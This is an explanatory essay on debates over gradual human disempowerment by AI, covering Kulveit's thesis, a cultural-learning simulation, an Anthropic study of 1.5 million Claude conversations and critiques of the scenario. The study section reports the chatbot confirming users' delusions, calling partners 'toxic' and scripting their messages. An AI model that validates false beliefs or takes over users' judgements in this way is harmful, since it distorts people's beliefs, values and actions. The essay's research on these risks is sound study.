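The figures match those of the historian J. B. Peires, who also estimates that about 85% of Xhosa men obeyed the prophecies. A lung disease was already killing the herds, which makes the belief less bizarre than it sounds. *Examining the Unseen Reasons Behind the Xhosa Cattle Killing*, an essay that draws on Peires, suggests that many owners would rather slaughter their animals than watch them suffocate.

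Kulveit's account of the community's fate needs more correction, because the Xhosa did not die out. The famine broke up many settlements, and more than 29,000 Xhosa had registered for work in the Cape Colony by the end of 1857, but a commenter on Kulveit's essay pointed out that the Xhosa now number more than nine million. Most of the believers must have survived, and they had seen that the dead did not rise. Belief in the prophecy seems to have ended mainly because it failed in public, rather than because the believers died. That safeguard can work whether people or machines spread a prophecy, as long as survivors can see that it failed.

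A virus that kills its hosts too quickly has fewer chances to infect others, which tends to limit how deadly it can become. That limit protects only the species the virus depends on. Nipah virus, for example, lives in fruit bats, usually without making them ill, but it often kills the people who catch it. Those deaths make little difference to its survival because it persists in bats. Kulveit thinks ideas that spread mainly between AI systems could likewise be "arbitrarily bad for humans" without dying out.

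The essay's example of an idea spreading this way is a pizza recipe. In May 2024 Google's AI told users to add glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, advice that came from an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote an article, which AI systems were soon citing to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. As with Sydney, the idea could spread further only after a human found it funny.

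One commenter objected that the same argument would wrongly predict the destruction of the Xhosa, since most of the world's ideas can spread without Xhosa believers but have not evolved to wipe them out. This may be partly because those ideas still need other people, whose bodies and basic wants are much like those of the Xhosa. Humans would lack that indirect protection in a culture carried by machines. Still, the example shows that a group can survive for a long time among ideas that do not depend on it.

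Another commenter asked why AI culture would be hostile to people rather than indifferent. Indifference is enough to support the claim in Kulveit's essay that harm would have no limit, but the absence of a limit doesn't make harm likely. Harm would be more likely if successful ideas got people to pay for their spread, as Kulveit expects, and this is plausible while people own the computers. It is less clear why ideas that spread among language models would be good at persuading humans, and a third commenter expected them to exploit quirks of the models instead.

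Asked for concrete examples, Kulveit gave several:

- People decide that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors and give them their wealth.
- They copy their minds into computers, with unclear results, or "merge" with AI in a way that leaves them as puppets.
- They plug themselves into machines that produce constant pleasure and stop caring about anything else.
- AI-influenced culture restricts human freedom little by little in the name of preventing harm.
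- An ideology claims to have solved morality and asks people to spend their resources on something more or less random.

None of these examples requires a coup. One commenter proposed reserving the term "gradual disempowerment" for such cases, in which the police still protect property and elections still take place, because AI safety researchers had already studied violent takeovers for years. But the commenter doubted that the examples amounted to a special kind of crisis, arguing that people with enormous wealth will probably spend much of it badly by their own standards, with or without AI culture, and that being talked out of a fortune differs only in degree. This argument is persuasive for a single foolish purchase, since the buyer can choose better next time, but less so for someone who has given away everything or can no longer want anything else.

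### Aligned to what, and to whom?

Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. In replying to Davidson, Kulveit used it to describe AI that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. Kulveit thinks everyone could be disempowered even if AI met that standard, but agrees that the danger depends on misalignment if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity would want after full reflection. Clearer definitions don't end the dispute, because Davidson said gradual disempowerment would be much less worrying with AI that met even the lower standard than with AI that seeks power. Davidson also doubts that AI could stay half-aligned for long, because millions of fast AI researchers would either improve its alignment or, if they were badly misaligned, hold the work back.

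They also disagree about whom AI would obey. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution rather than the people who nominally run it. Britain, for example, still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee this and change the AI's goals. Another commenter pointed out that British kings lost power through open conflict. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II was driven from the throne. That history looks more like an AI takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

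Ordinary citizens may have less control over their AI than officials have over theirs. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that governments probably would not let people use AI to organise really effective opposition, so the public might get restricted versions while the state kept the full ones. Davidson's honest advisers would then warn the powerful but not everyone else, which would help concentrate power. Duvenaud added that even good advice might not be enough, because countries can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it.

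The hardest disagreement is about preferences that AI has helped to form. Davidson judges decisions by whether they are good for people or match what people would have wanted, even if AI makes nearly all of them. Kulveit answers in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* that money and votes don't protect people once something has hijacked their preferences, and that the Xhosa would have voted to kill their cattle. But people have always persuaded one another, and the commenter who brought up Voltaire thought Voltaire succeeded partly because he was right. Suppose a woman leaves her fortune to an AI companion after ten years of conversation. She owned the money and chose freely, so an economist would say she kept her influence to the end. Whether she really did depends on what happened in those conversations, especially whether she could have heard the other side and changed her mind.

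## What a model, usage data and sociology added in 2026

Most of the dispute in 2025 relied on imagined cases and historical analogies. In 2026 researchers simulated how AI might change the way people learn from one another, and counted how often real conversations with a chatbot risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. A critic drawing on social theory argued that people would resist disempowerment far more than the 2025 paper allows.

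### Copying the best performer

The simulation in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, February 2026) builds on a 2004 model in which Joseph Henrich tried to explain how skills accumulate over generations. In Henrich's model, everyone in a population tries to copy its most skilled member. Most fall short, but their results vary, and in a large enough population somebody usually ends up slightly better than the person they copied. The next generation copies that person instead. Progress therefore depends on rare lucky or inventive learners, and a population whose members all produce decent, nearly identical copies may stop improving.

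Two numbers describe the learning. The average error, α, is roughly how far a typical learner falls short of the best performer, and the spread, β, is how widely results vary. Both are high for creative writing, because it is hard to imitate and people's attempts differ greatly, and both are low for business writing.

Zhong and colleagues assume that AI lowers both the error and the spread, by amounts that depend on how people use it. Someone who uses AI as a *complement* asks it for suggestions but still writes the essay, while someone who uses it as a *substitute* has it write the essay. In the main comparison, complement use cuts the error by 20% and the spread by 5%, and substitute use halves both. People in the model also copy how others use AI, and the more skilled someone is, the more likely others are to copy them.

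In a single mixed population, substitute use drives out both complement use and doing without AI because it gives each person better results straight away. Zhong and colleagues also compared two separate populations, one in which 10% of people began as complement users and one in which 10% began as substitute users, running each simulation 100 times. The population with substitute users had the higher median skill at first, but the one with complement users overtook it after 18 generations of learning.

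An illustration with chosen values makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that all *N* members of a population copy the same person and use AI in the same way. On average, the best of their results will differ from that person's skill by about

−α + β(ln *N* + 0.577).

The first term is the usual loss in copying. The second is the benefit of many attempts, which grows with the number of people and with the variety of their results. (The 0.577 comes from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail that the model uses for learning results.) With 100 people, an error of 5 and a spread of 1, the figures are:

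| Use of AI | Error α | Spread β | Change in the best skill per generation | Average learner, compared with the person copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | +0.18 | −4.42 |
| Complement | 4 | 0.95 | +0.92 | −3.45 |
| Substitute | 2.5 | 0.5 | +0.09 | −2.21 |

Substitute use gives the average learner the best result, so it spreads. But the best substitute user barely improves on the previous best, and the next generation starts from there. If separate populations of substitute and complement users started at the same level, the average complement user would be ahead by the third generation.

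These results depend heavily on the assumed percentages. Complement use speeds up progress because it is assumed to reduce error four times as much as it reduces spread. If it cut both by 20%, the best skill would rise by only 0.15 per generation, slightly less than without AI. Substitute use halves both error and spread, which halves the rate of change whether skills are growing or disappearing. A population of 50 would lose 0.51 points per generation without AI and 0.26 with substitute use.

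Zhong and colleagues also tested whether competition between groups could protect complement use. They divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups, one starting without AI, one with some complement users and one with some substitute users. Complement use eventually spread through all three when 85% of people's encounters were within their own group, but substitute use took over when the groups had no boundaries. A boundary gives complement users time to benefit from their variety before the quick gains of substitute users lead them to switch. In a wider set of runs, the boundary had to be stronger, with more than about 90% of learning taking place inside the group.

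This is a milder form of group selection than the one in the 2025 paper, because it works through people imitating a more successful group and doesn't require anyone to starve. It still requires more separation than most modern communities have. If Robin Hanson is right that national cultures are merging into a single elite culture, little of this protection remains. The simulation also understates the drawbacks of isolation, because people in it always learn the skill itself from members of their own group. A real community that stopped listening to outsiders would miss their good ideas as well as their bad habits. The paper's less drastic practical advice is to keep boundaries between organisations and to train many specialised AI models on different data instead of a few general ones on the same data.

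Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their results show what could happen under certain assumptions. They chose starting values that made the system sensitive to AI, and note that researchers cite Henrich's model far more often than they test it. Short experiments suggest that AI makes people's work more alike, but nobody has followed the effect over generations of learners. AI might also speed up learning so much that culture reaches a very high level before it stalls.

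The model also concerns a different danger from the one Kulveit and colleagues fear most. All its learners are people, and they decide whom to copy. AI narrows the range of what they produce, but it never passes ideas to other AI systems or chooses which ideas survive. The simulation therefore supports the claim that sensible individual choices can together make culture worse for everyone, but it doesn't test whether a culture could continue without a human audience.

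### A million and a half conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied what people ask of AI. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. The first two authors work at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

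The study defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom show any of this directly, so the study mostly measures *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation is of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. If a user asks whether vague symptoms mean a rare disease and the chatbot confirms it without reservation, the potential for distorted beliefs is severe, whether or not the user believes the answer.

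Two Claude models classified the conversations without anyone reading them. A small model first removed those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical requests. A larger one then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The first filter also wrongly removed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations.

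Anthropic gives the approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In the severe cases involving beliefs, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were prophets or that intelligence agencies were watching them. In those involving values, it called users' partners "toxic", and users accepted the judgment. In those involving actions, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users usually asked for this help and rarely objected to the responses.

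Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about society and culture or about health. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of the Claude traffic and so lowers the overall average.

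The researchers also looked for harm that had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, they found evidence that users had acted on distorted beliefs, and in 0.018%, that users had acted against their own values. Some people sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to complain that "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

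User ratings partly fit Tom Davidson's expectation that people would abandon AI systems that visibly harmed them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that were not their own. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave high ratings. Consumer choice may therefore correct harms that people notice but do little about mistaken beliefs they still hold. Because users chose which conversations to rate, the sample may not be representative.

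In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic cannot say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or better models may have given them fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so that troubling conversations made up a larger share of the sample.

Sharma and colleagues suggest a link to the larger thesis. People will probably compete with people who work alongside AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If these human-AI teams are more productive but their work expresses values their human members don't hold, culture could start to drift while people still appear to be making it.

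The study doesn't test that link, because it measures risk in single conversations rather than influence over culture. Someone could have accurate beliefs, act on their own values and still have no effect on what their society reads or admires. The study could also miss a cultural shift. If a chatbot gave millions of people mostly balanced advice that leaned slightly in the same direction, the classifier might flag none of the conversations, even if public opinion moved.

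### How much of culture does AI make?

Kulveit and colleagues asked for a more direct measure, the proportion of widely consumed content made mainly by AI. The best recent figures mostly cover what people and machines publish, which is easier to count than what people read.

The most careful estimate for the web as a whole comes from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study. The researchers ran about 490,000 English-language pages from the public web archive Common Crawl through Open Pangram, a program that looks for statistical differences between human and AI writing. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, more than a third did.

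AI detectors make mistakes, but the one used for the Pew data flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If most of those were false alarms, such errors explain only a small part of the later rise. In 2026, about a tenth of .com pages showed signs of AI writing, compared with about 1% of pages on the .edu and .gov domains used by American universities and government bodies.

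The search-marketing firm Graphite looked only at new articles and found a higher AI share, 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. It sampled 55,400 articles and lists from the same archive, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). AI's share rose to 48% within two years of ChatGPT's release but has stayed at around half since early 2025. That is far below Europol's estimate of 90% of online content by 2026, reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). So far, cheap AI writing has not pushed human writers steadily out of publishing.

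Both web studies give an article that nobody opens the same weight as one that a million people read. Music streaming data can separate what is uploaded from what is played. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that by July 2026, AI-generated tracks made up more than half of daily uploads to the French streaming service Deezer but had little effect on streams. The company was also planning to delete tracks that nobody had played for months. Deezer identifies AI music with its own detection tool. By October it had excluded more than 42 million such tracks from its recommendations, Wendel (2026) reported for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

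*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57% of people had fully AI-generated music in their playlists, according to Deezer's internal data, while 74% of streaming users surveyed in eight countries did not think they had any. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of people would have AI music in their playlists without realising it. The 57% doesn't measure how much AI music people listen to, since a single track in a long playlist could be enough to count.

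Deezer's figures therefore come closest to the data Kulveit and colleagues wanted, but they cover only one service, which excludes AI music from its recommendations. People's listening habits could be very different on a platform that promoted it. Neither these figures nor the web studies cover video, which many people spend much of their time watching.

### Would people let it happen quietly?

Most people in the Deezer survey wanted labels on AI music, and 69% thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues pays too little attention to such reactions. His critique also covers Atoosa Kasirzadeh's earlier account of accumulating AI harms.

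Jedlička mainly objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. In the 2025 paper, for example, companies use economic power to influence politics and gain more economic power. But harm can provoke a response that limits it. Job losses may lead to a strike, and the strike to rules on automation. American screenwriters demanded such rules in 2023. Jedlička argues that leaving out such responses makes people appear as "relatively static onlookers".

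Interpretation is part of what is missing. People will respond to what they think AI is doing as well as to what it does. A sound bank can fail in this way, if enough customers believe it is about to and withdraw their money. If workers blame AI for lay-offs caused by bad management, their anger at AI will still have political effects.

People may also organise. Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm workers attacked threshing machines. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such protests was often short-lived, but many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, facing movements of people who have lost work or autonomy.

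The same division could appear in private life. Some people may become attached to AI. In one study that Jedlička cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o look like early examples of such attachment. Others may react against an AI that seems to restrict them, because people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to recover it.

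Countries will differ too. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over both technology and public debate. For all these reasons, Jedlička expects disempowerment in some places and backlash, regulation or open conflict in others. People's belief that a decisive AI breakthrough is coming could also cause a break in social life, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". That break could delay or prevent the breakthrough.

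Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily". They fear corporate lobbying and the automated suppression of protest, and also that states could use AI to influence culture in ways that make it harder for people to organise. Yet the paper's remedies depend on people organising. They include mandatory human oversight, faster democratic processes and better tools for collective bargaining, supported by international agreements. The paper recommends opposition without working out how it would fare against the incentives the paper describes. Jedlička's criticism is fair to the scenario but less so to the paper as a whole.

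If people resist while employers and armies still need them, they may win lasting rules, but they will have less to bargain with once AI has taken over the work. Jedlička's examples come from societies that still depended on human labour, so they are much better evidence that early resistance can work than that late resistance can.

They also deal more with jobs than with culture, where people may not realise that they have lost anything. Conflict could even make cultural disempowerment worse. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a future in which AI systems use most people as a resource in cultural battles that those people struggle to understand. A bitter conflict between AI's supporters and opponents, with both sides relying on AI to persuade the public, could come close to that.

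Jedlička does not claim to predict which scenario will occur, and accepts that events could follow the gradual one for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. Suppressing the unrest might then strengthen the existing order for decades. The critique gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or uniform, but much weaker reasons to think that people would win.

Sahoo's proposal of June 2026 would give people formal means of resisting cultural change. Assemblies of citizens chosen by lot would set binding rules for AI systems that influence culture and review new kinds of these systems before release. Regulators would enforce the rules, monitor an index of human influence and coordinate through an international body. Sahoo applies the scheme only to a hypothetical companion app and leaves empirical testing to future work.
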